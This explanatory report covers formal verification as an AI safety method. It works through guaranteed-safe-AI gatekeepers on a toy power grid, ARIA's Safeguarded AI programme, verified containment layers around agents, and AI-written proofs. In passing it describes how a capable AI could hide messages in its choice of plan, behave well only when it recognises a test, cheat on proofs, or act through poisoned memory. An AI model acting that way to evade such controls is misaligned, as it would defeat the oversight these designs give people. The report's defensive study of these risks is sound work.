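Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They define a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. Using a set allows for cases where the exact probabilities are unknown. For example, engineers who know only that a failure has a probability of at most 1% can include every distribution consistent with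 that limit.

The specification ψ (psi) assigns a value from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a world model m. The value might be the probability of a blackout. The verifier has to show that it lies in a permitted range, for example

*ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.00001.*

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
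|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
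| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written, from parts that people have audited | The same, using the system's internal values |
| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, concentrating on likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
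| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier of at least level 8 necessary for strong guarantees. The top levels for the specification and the world model are often out of reach. A level 7 specification would be much like Agarwal's A*, which nobody can write down. A level 5 world model may suit a sensor but not the people who use it.

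### A small power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a British research programme, suggests balancing electricity grids as an early application. The following example is invented and much simpler than a real grid.

An AI agent runs a grid for 24 hours. It decides how many spare generators to keep ready and, every hour, how much to charge or discharge a battery that holds 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The engineers' world model has two parts:

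- In any hour, demand may differ from the forecast by up to 10 MWh in either direction, and the battery makes up the difference. The engineers assign no probabilities within that range.
- In any hour, the number of spare generators falls by one with a probability of at most 1%. If any are missing, it rises by one with a probability of at least 10%.

The specification requires that the battery never runs empty or overfills, and that the probability of running out of spares during the day is at most one in 100,000. In this model, a blackout can happen only if one of these failures occurs, so the specification also limits the probability of a blackout to one in 100,000.

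A real specification would have to limit cost as well, because an agent could meet this one by keeping a hundred generators running. Dalrymple also wants specifications to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Otherwise an agent could fail the specification because of a storm whose effects no controller could have prevented.

### Barrier functions

Suppose the agent closes half the gap between the battery's charge s and 50 MWh every hour. If w is the forecast error, then

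*next s = s + (50 − s)/2 − w, with w between −10 and 10.*

A barrier function B gives every state a number. It proves that the system stays safe if it meets three conditions: B is at most 0 at the start, B is above 0 in every unsafe state, and a state where B is at most 0 always leads to another such state. Here one can use

*B(s) = |s − 50| − 20.*

B is −20 if the battery starts at 50 MWh, and 30 if the battery is empty or full. Whenever B is at most 0, the charge is within 20 MWh of 50. The agent's rule reduces that distance to at most 10 MWh, and the forecast error adds at most 10, so the charge is still within 20 MWh of 50 an hour later. By induction, the battery stays between 30 and 70 MWh as long as the world model is right.

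### Supermartingales

No barrier can rule out a long run of generator failures, because each failure has some probability. For random events, engineers can use a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, such as a gambler's money in a casino.

If k is the number of spare generators, let

*V(k) = 10^−k.*

V is 1 when no spares are left. Losing a spare multiplies V by ten, which adds 9V, and regaining one divides V by ten, which subtracts 0.9V. The expected change is therefore at most

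*0.01 × 9V − 0.1 × 0.9V = 0.*

When every spare is available, none can return, so V may rise by up to 0.09V on average in that hour. If the agent starts with six spares, the expected value of V after 24 hours is at most

*10^−6 + 24 × 0.09 × 10^−6 ≈ 3.2 × 10^−6.*

V is never negative, and if we stop the clock when the spares run out, V equals 1 at that point. The probability of running out therefore can't be higher than the expected value of V. That expected value is at most about three in a million, so the probability meets the limit.

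With five spares, the same calculation gives 32 in a million, and the verdict is "unknown". This cheaper plan is in fact safe enough, because the grid would run out only if it lost a spare in at least five of the 24 hours, which has a probability of less than four in a million. Someone who thought to count losses could certify the plan.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

There are infinitely many functions to choose from, and most of them don't work as certificates. But to check V, a program only has to test one inequality for each number of spares, whoever proposed it. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching, because a bad certificate will fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a certificate to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to recognising the needle.

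When nobody can write a suitable function by hand, researchers can train a neural network to serve as one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann calls these networks neural certificates and expects them to be far easier to check than to find.

Checking can still take a lot of computation. If a neural network controlled the battery, the third barrier condition would have to hold for its output at every charge from 30 to 70 MWh, and proving that is the NP-complete problem from earlier sections. The cersyve benchmark requires proofs of this kind, but only for systems far smaller than a national grid. There is much less to check if the AI submits a fixed schedule for the day instead of a network that will choose the actions.

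### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's plan puts a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The gatekeeper allows an action only if it comes with a valid certificate, and otherwise hands control to a simpler backup.

The backup makes the proofs easier. From any charge between 0 and 100 MWh, the half-gap rule brings the battery to between 15 and 85 MWh an hour later. The AI can therefore take any action that is certain to leave the next charge between 0 and 100. If the battery holds 30 MWh and the AI proposes selling 15, the next charge will be between 5 and 25, so the gatekeeper can allow it. If the AI proposes selling 25, the battery might run empty, so the backup takes over. The gatekeeper needs to check only the next hour, although the guarantee lasts all day. Nora Ammann describes this type of design, called the black-box simplex architecture, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe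 AI*.

A very capable AI might also hide a message or a side effect in a plan that meets the specification. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, the choice between them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution, so that the AI can only give that plan or decline. For the grid, the specification could require the cheapest safe plan, with a rule for breaking ties. Such a proof would be harder to find than a proof of safety alone.

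### When the world model is wrong

The bound of three in a million assumes that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

*(1 − ε)^n.*

If ε is 0.1% per hour, this is 97.6% for a day. The remaining 2.4% is more than 7,000 times the risk the certificate allows. To keep the total risk within one in 100,000, ε would have to be below about one in 3.5 million. By the formula for clean tests, confirming that with 95% confidence would take some 1,200 years of error-free hourly records. The calculation is pessimistic, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a blackout, but the world model is still a much larger source of risk than the proof.

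The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the grid loses only one spare at a time. A storm could disable several at once, so the engineers might want to consider rival theories of how generators fail. Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the framework, has proposed a "cautious scientist" AI that learns from the data how probable each of many theories is, and uses those probabilities to limit harm.

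Suppose the original theory puts the risk of running out at 3.2 in a million, and a storm theory puts it at one in 1,000. If the data leave the storm theory with a probability of only 2%, the average risk is

*0.98 × 0.0000032 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000023.*

That is over the limit, so the gatekeeper would reject the plan even though the storm theory is probably false.

An average can mislead if the probabilities are poor. A stricter gatekeeper would require the plan to be safe under every theory that is still plausible, and the supermartingale argument gives a threshold for plausibility. Suppose one theory on the list is true, and divide its starting probability by its current one. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value is never higher than its current value, so the chance of it ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. A gatekeeper that keeps every theory with more than a hundredth of its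 starting probability therefore has at least a 99% chance of never discarding the true one. As long as it keeps the true theory, the true risk is no greater than the highest risk under any theory it has kept.

The remaining 1% is much too large for the grid's specification. Lowering it requires keeping more theories, so fewer plans pass. The bound also fails if the true theory was never on the list. These exact calculations are usually impractical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximations that improve with more computation, but at any point an approximation may have missed a theory that matters.

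Engineers can add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they differ. This helps when demand changes slowly, but in a storm the monitor might detect the error only after the generators have failed.

### Physics, biology and people

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no one has a complete set of rules for physics or biology. Even with such rules, he argues, a prover would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would not fail because of bugs, though nobody proved that the spacecraft would land.

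Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. This answers the point about starting conditions well, at least for a grid. The engineers need to know only that the total error stays within 10 MWh, not when each household will boil a kettle.

Someone still has to justify the assumption that errors stay within 10 MWh. Engineers could assume a wider range to be safe, but then the proof may fail. The half-gap rule keeps the battery within its limits for errors of up to 25 MWh. No rule could do this for errors above 50 MWh, because one bad hour could empty or overfill a half-full battery. Decades of records could support a useful limit on errors for an electricity grid, but there are no such records for an AI that does things nobody has done before.

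Dickson also objects to promises of zero risk, but Martinez Suñe points out that the framework does not depend on a 0% failure rate. A specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, as in the grid example.

The dispute is sharpest over biology. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson thinks this would require simulating the human body, and notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, made a similar objection in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimated that the proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

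Ammann answers that one could instead check whether any protein encoded by a virus can help it enter a human cell, by modelling each pair of viral protein and cell-surface protein in a tiny patch of membrane. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. This test is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, though she concedes that the wider defence system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts, and it would miss a sequence that codes for a poison.

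Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind something simpler, a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, perhaps kept by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine keeps to the list without proving anything about biology. But the proof would cover only what the machine makes, and the claim that the approved sequences are harmless would rest on the board's judgement.

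People are harder to model than viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for every behaviour in some set, as with the forecast errors, but if the set includes everything a person might do after talking to a persuasive AI, little will be provable. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. Ammann does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as grids and supply chains. Designers of these systems can also restrict the AI's output to a schedule, which gives it little opportunity to persuade anyone.

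Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their effects, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model could be an unreadable set of weights, while the framework needs one that people can audit. Some kinds of harm also take little foresight, since breaking a power grid is easier than predicting how it will behave.

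### Does the framework only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks its advocates promise too much. He argues that even a small language model is far too large to verify, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat the model's rounded numbers as real numbers. This is a strong objection to proofs about a model's weights, but a gatekeeper checks the AI's plan instead, and the framework makes no assumption about how the AI produced that plan.

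Hatfield-Dodds's second argument applies to the framework. A developer who has proved that a system is safe according to a world model must still convince people that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend that time asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the grid example, an outside expert could read the assumption that spares fail one at a time and object to it. The same assumption could go unnoticed inside a network trained on mild winters. This is an advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The people who list what could go wrong will also write the world model, so if they forget about storms, neither method will cover them.

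Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that society can stay safe by using AI only as a tool, for instance to write verified software. He argues that machine learning will remain better at some tasks, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers. A gatekeeper can prevent this only where every action has to pass through it. It can protect against someone who runs a capable model without a gatekeeper only by making the systems that person might attack more secure.

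### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea. *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (The Next Web, April 2024) reported that ARIA would spend £59 million on it. Dalrymple directed the programme, which had three parts. The first would create a language for world models and specifications, with a proof checker. The second would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. The third would use gatekeepers in real industries.

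Dalrymple also had a political aim. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that rival countries and companies could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. For such an agreement to be rational, the approach would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part, and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA cancelled the award in November. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway. He had already thought he would probably choose none of the applicants.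 ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids, although existing projects could finish. One project had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had hoped that gatekeepers would be a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service. That hope rested partly on the assumption that the most dangerous models would not be openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

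Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and in her May 2026 plan she judges that international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before the main work began, and none of its stated reasons is a failed technical test, so the decision is not evidence that gatekeepers can't work. ARIA says its belief in the vision is "unchanged", though a funder has an obvious interest in saying so. The changes do count against the original strategy, which needed time, political agreement and limits on access to powerful models. They also leave untested the central technical claim that a learned controller with proved safety limits could outperform uncertified ones on an important system. Dalrymple had wanted to show this, at least in simulation,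 but ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to do so.

The new plan still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, but the programme ends in 2027. For now, ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each finished system. The grants are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. When Dalrymple announced the change of course, his leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A proof about the firewall would need a model of the attacker but not of the grid.

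## Can the software around the model be proved instead?

The software that runs an AI agent can block some of the agent's actions, much as a firewall blocks some messages. A language model produces only text, so an agent can read a file or make a payment only if an ordinary program turns that text into a request and carries it out. Developers could therefore leave the model unverified and prove that this program never carries out a forbidden request, whatever text the model produces.

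### A spending limit

Suppose an agent buys office supplies and may spend at most £500 a day. In this invented example, the software accepts only one kind of request, pay(n), where n is a whole number of pounds and at least 0. The software keeps a running total s, which starts at 0 each morning, and follows one rule:

*If s + n ≤ 500, pay n and add it to s. Otherwise do nothing.*

The specification is that s never exceeds 500. If the rule allows a payment, the new total is s + n, which is at most 500. If it doesn't, the total stays the same. Since s starts at 0, it stays within the limit for any sequence of requests.

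A careless programmer might check only that s is below 500. A verifier would reject that version with a counterexample, such as s = 490 and n = 100, which brings the total to 590. Testers could easily miss the fault if the model placed only small orders during testing.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds whether the requests come from a helpful model, a random number generator or a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The impossibility results from earlier sections don't apply, since nobody has to predict what the model will do. The proof would also still hold if developers retrained the model.

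### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a general theorem. The program between the model and the world, which the paper calls the containment layer, accepts typed actions. These are requests of a few fixed kinds with fixed fields, such as pay(n). In the proof, the model is a procedure with no code inside. The verifier can assume only that this procedure returns some typed action, so the proof has to cover all of them. Programmers call this "havoc" semantics.

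The theorem treats the layer as a system that moves from state to state. In state s, an action a leads to an event e and a new state s′. The event is an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, or "no effect" if the layer rejects the action. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition that each step either meets or fails.

There are two descriptions of the layer. The abstract one, M, is short enough for a person to understand, and the concrete one, I, follows the software more closely. For the supplies agent, M could store only the total spent, while I stores a list of the day's payments. Their states match if the payments on the list add up to the total, and a bank transfer of £30 in I matches the event "pay 30" in M. The theorem has two assumptions:

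1. Every step of M obeys the policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. I refines M. Their starting states match, and whenever I takes a step from a matching state, M can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If M's step obeys its policy, so does I's.

Every step of I therefore obeys the policy, however the model chooses its actions. To prove this, we can build a matching run of M for any run of I, one step at a time, using the same actions. The first assumption covers every run of M, so every step of the matching run obeys the policy. By the second assumption, every step of the run of I does too. If the model chooses at random, its choices still form one of the sequences that the proof covers.

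The mathematics is a short induction in a style that IronFleet had already used. The new part is applying it to an agent's software without assuming anything about the model. Dafny checks both assumptions for a particular layer, and a developer learns of a mistake in the refinement when the proof fails.

To extend the result to deployed software, Moon and Varshney add a third assumption, "effect exclusivity", which requires every effect the agent can have on the outside to pass through the layer and correspond to an event in the model. The theorem depends on this assumption but doesn't prove it.

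### Which rules a layer can enforce

The theorem applies to properties that Moon and Varshney call boundary-enforceable, meaning that a program can decide them from the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the layer's own state. Examples include a list of permitted network addresses and a ban on changing a database or tampering with monitoring software. Truthfulness is not boundary-enforceable, because the layer would have to interpret the model's words.

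The earlier ban on calling delete_database is boundary-enforceable, but an agent might delete the data by other means. A narrow interface removes much of this problem. For example, the supplies agent can only pay, so it has no action that deletes anything. But if the interface includes an action that can run any command, the proof about the layer adds very little, and safety depends on whatever limits those commands.

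The designer therefore has to decide what the agent needs to do. Moon and Varshney count this as an advantage, since outsiders can inspect and dispute a list of permitted actions more easily than the effects of training. But many agents are useful because they can take a wide range of actions. A programming agent has to run programs that nobody has seen before, and no short list of actions covers that work.

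### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. A developer arranges an agent's steps in a graph, and the software selects the next step based on the action it receives. The verified version accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules. The agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

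Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. A model given the code might write a specification that just describes what the code does, so the pipeline provided only the interface and a template for the step that wrote the safety property. The pipeline then made two damaged versions of each proof, one with most of its content removed and one with a plausible mistake added. It rejected the specification if Dafny still accepted either version.

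The researchers ran the pipeline four times, on an agent that reads files and on one that answers questions from retrieved documents. Dafny proved every obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny also translated the verified code into Python. When the researchers sent this program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

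One comparison showed that a specification can pass every check even when one of its rules is vacuously true. The template suited the file-reading agent but had no field for some of what the other agent did. When the model could see the other agent's code, it left a field of the template empty, so the rule about that field had nothing to apply to. When the model could not see the code, it used the field to represent a similar effect, which gave the rule some content. Moon and Varshney want a further check that each rule applies to at least one reachable state.

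This is good evidence that the method works on a small layer. It doesn't show how much effort the method would take on a framework with dozens of kinds of action, which Moon and Varshney name as the next test. They also don't report how well agents do their work under the policy, which matters because a layer that rejected every action would satisfy all three rules.

They argue that no method that acts on the model itself can give a guarantee for every case. That is fair for today's large language models but too strong in general, because verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks for every input in a stated region.

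### What the proof leaves out

A verified layer can still carry out harmful actions that the policy permits. The supplies agent can spend £500 on things nobody needs. An agent allowed to write to customers can mislead them without breaking any rule about addresses or message counts. A containment layer checks only the request and its own records, so it can't reject an action because of its consequences, as a gatekeeper with a world model could in principle.

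The policy may also fail to express what its author wanted. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that buy supplies, each with a verified limit of £500 a day. Together they can spend £500,000 a day, and every proof will still be correct. The company would need a shared record of spending and a policy that caps the total.

The other gap is effect exclusivity. The theorem doesn't cover effects outside the modelled interface, and the model of PocketFlow leaves out concurrency (several operations running at once), timing and hardware faults. The trusted base includes the policy, the relations between the two descriptions, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the model's output into typed actions. The layer also runs on an operating system, which can have faults of its own. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a security flaw that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade, and recommend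 running the layer inside a sandbox to limit the damage from such faults.

They maintain that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but the theorem assumes effect exclusivity, and a gap there may do no harm until a model is capable enough to find it, when it could become serious. The evidence for that assumption therefore has to improve as models do.

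*PerMIT* (2026) applies the same strategy to memory. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker's text could enter those notes and influence what the agent does later. The paper presents a memory system with integrity theorems checked in Lean. One theorem compares runs that face different attacks. If the runs meet its conditions on their transcripts and the approved memory they start from, they end with the same record of actions, replies and protected data. The theorem holds for any strategy the agent might follow.

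The Lean proofs cover the single-user version, but not the system's probability bounds or the protocol for sharing trust among many users. Writing the proofs also led the researchers to correct their specification.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proving properties of whole programs took too much work for all but a few projects. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and 435 lines of verified code per person-year. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight lines of proof per line of code.

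Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make proofs much cheaper, since a model whose proof fails the check can simply try again.

Measurements from 2026 support the prediction. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust code on average, though the cost varies a lot with the algorithm and the model. At $3 a line, proofs for a program as long as seL4 would cost about $26,000. A kernel is probably harder to verify than cryptographic routines, so the actual cost could be much higher, but 20 person-years of expert work would cost millions.

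Other projects show how quickly AI agents can now produce proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, although porting is easier than proving a compiler correct for the first time. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, and the language's own verifier proved 49,280 conditions. In mathematics, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

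*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and argues that verification now saves time overall, because agents write code faster than anyone could check it without verification. The argument rests on one project, though its developers measured the costs and logged the errors.

The study of cryptographic software found that models still try to "cheat", and a checker can't prevent every kind of cheating. Lean lets an author mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. It tracks which theorems depend on such gaps, and *PerMIT* reports that its main theorems have none. Lean has no similar way to detect a theorem that is true but too weak to be useful.

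### Turning tests into theorems

The largest study so far avoided writing most specifications from scratch. Developers often test software by fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds large numbers of automatically generated inputs to a library and looks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Researchers at Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, noticed that each of these test programs suggests a theorem:

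*For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally.*

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of this kind for the compiled code of 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the number of test programs, or entry points, at 239. A program exits normally only if it does not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own built-in checks.

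Each result is in effect an audit of ordinary software over a bounded set of inputs. That set contains more than 10^150,000,000 inputs, and fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude wrote them in Rocq, using about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are far too long for anyone to read, but people need to review only the trusted base.

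Trying to prove the theorems also exposed bugs, as it had with TimSort. Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer, so these theorems are much weaker than full correctness. In one of the study's two stronger examples, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour.

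That description could itself be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports 99.95% agreement and attributes the differences to known edge cases. These tests checked the specification against the software people already use, which the proof could not do.

The theorems cover only the code that the test programs reach, running on a model of Linux and RISC-V, an openly published processor design. They don't cover multithreading (running several parts of a program at once), dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) or hardware faults. The researchers acknowledge that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them dynamically.

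### Closer to the software people run

RISC-V is convenient for proofs because its instructions are simple. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are much harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

Even a tiny x86 program runs a lot of code before its own first line. In one standard library, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps for the RISC-V version in the study by Anthropic and Theorem.

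Both projects verify compiled programs, which are the instructions that the processor carries out. Unlike proofs about source code, their proofs do not depend on the compiler to translate the code correctly. Leip adds that one model of the processor can be used for programs in many languages.

The x86 theorem still depends on a long list of assumptions, including one specific processor model, a single-threaded program and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during startup. Leip calls the release a research preview, and the work began only in mid-September 2026.

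Google DeepMind applied the approach to Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that a system called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions", in a proof of more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines for the study as a whole.

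Researchers had long been able to prove properties of a protocol's design, but a programmer can still implement a sound design badly. AlphaProof Code's proofs are about compiled code. They cover a small program that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages, but not all of Signal's library.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and AI agents wrote the proofs. As a test, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was unsafe. This is useful evidence that the specifications can distinguish good code from bad, although two bugs are a small sample.

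### Where people are still needed

People had to review only about 1% of the code in the Signal project. If that means 1% of the Lean code, they still had to review about 65,000 lines, and a mistake in those lines could make the proofs misleading. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the model of the system.

Their example involves the kind of software that Moon and Varshney want to verify. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of corrections, some for race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very effective way to find bugs, but one that does not establish whether the code is correct. The race conditions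 also show that concurrency, which the PocketFlow proof leaves out, matters in real agent software.

An agent's software also depends on layers below it, including the operating system, the compiler and the network. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed experts about these layers for RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. They asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The projects above show that proofs are possible for several individual parts. But the proofs use different models of the machine and different assumptions, so they don't combine into a proof about a complete system. To get one, someone would have to show that each layer guarantees what the next one assumes.

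### What this adds to alignment

Verified software can limit what a misaligned model can do. This matters more as models get better at finding software faults, because an ordinary containment layer may have bugs that its developers never noticed. Within its formal model of the software, a proof rules out every violation of the containment policy, including those that only a very capable system would discover. Like other prohibitions, the policy does not require defining human values.

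The proof doesn't change what the model is trying to do. Inside a verified layer, the supplies agent will still favour a bad supplier just as readily, and an agent that gives dishonest advice can still cause harm through the people who follow it. A well-designed layer limits the loss from some mistakes about a model's aims to a known amount, such as £500 a day. If the company wants to raise that limit, or let the agent sign contracts, it also needs evidence about the model.

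## Under what conditions can the approaches be combined?

A company that wants its supplies agent to sign contracts needs a proof about the software, tests of the model and perhaps an analysis of how the model works. Different people usually produce these with different tools, and their results don't automatically combine to support one conclusion.

### Four things that have to match

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot. One team has proved that the robot never hits a fixed obstacle on a dry floor, and another has measured how often the hospital's floors are wet. The hospital can combine the two results only under four conditions:

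1. Both concern the same version of the robot. If the manufacturer has changed the braking software since the proof, the proof is about a different machine.
2. Both use the same specification. The proof may count any contact as a collision, while the testers count only the collisions that staff report.
3. The domains fit together. If the proof covers completely dry floors and the other team counted only puddles, damp floors fall between the two.
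4. Another party can check the assumptions. Anyone with a tape measure can test whether the robot stops within one metre from full speed. "The brakes work normally" is too vague to test.

The first condition is harder to meet for language models than it looks. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the company uses a model internally. Evidence about the final checkpoint doesn't cover earlier ones. The same weights can also behave differently with different instructions or tools, so a "version" has to include those too.

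### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A standard way to combine proofs about separate components is to give each component a contract (A, G), where A is what it assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a valid implementation as one that satisfies "A implies G". Two components' proofs can be combined if the first component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption.

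The robot might have a small neural network that estimates the distance to an obstacle from eight ultrasound readings, and a controller that decides when to brake. Their contracts could be:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Each reading is accurate to 5 cm | The estimate is within 0.3 m of the true distance |
| Controller | The estimate is within 0.4 m of the true distance, and the floor is dry | The robot never hits a fixed obstacle |

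To prove the controller's contract, suppose the robot travels at up to 2 m/s and needs at most 1 m to stop on a dry floor. It gets a new distance estimate every 0.05 seconds and brakes as soon as an estimate is 1.5 m or less. If an estimate is above 1.5 m, the obstacle is more than 1.1 m away. The robot covers at most 0.1 m before the next estimate, so it still has more than 1 m to stop. By induction, a robot that starts more than 1 m from the obstacle never hits it.

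The network's guarantee that the estimate is off by at most 0.3 m implies the controller's assumption that it is off by at most 0.4 m. Together, the two contracts guarantee that the robot never hits a fixed obstacle if the readings are accurate and the floor is dry. The estimate does not appear in this conclusion because it only connects the two components. *Pacti* (2023) shows how to represent contracts so that software can carry out such steps.

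If the network could guarantee only 0.5 m, both proofs would still be correct, but they could not be combined. The engineers could then improve the network or make the robot brake at 1.6 m.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the estimates are accurate only below 2 metres per second, and the controller keeps to that speed only if the estimates are accurate. Both components could then fail at once without either breaking its contract. The engineers can repair the argument if each estimate depends only on the speed so far, and each change of speed depends only on the estimates so far. Then, again by induction, a robot that starts slowly stays below 2 metres per second and its estimates stay accurate.

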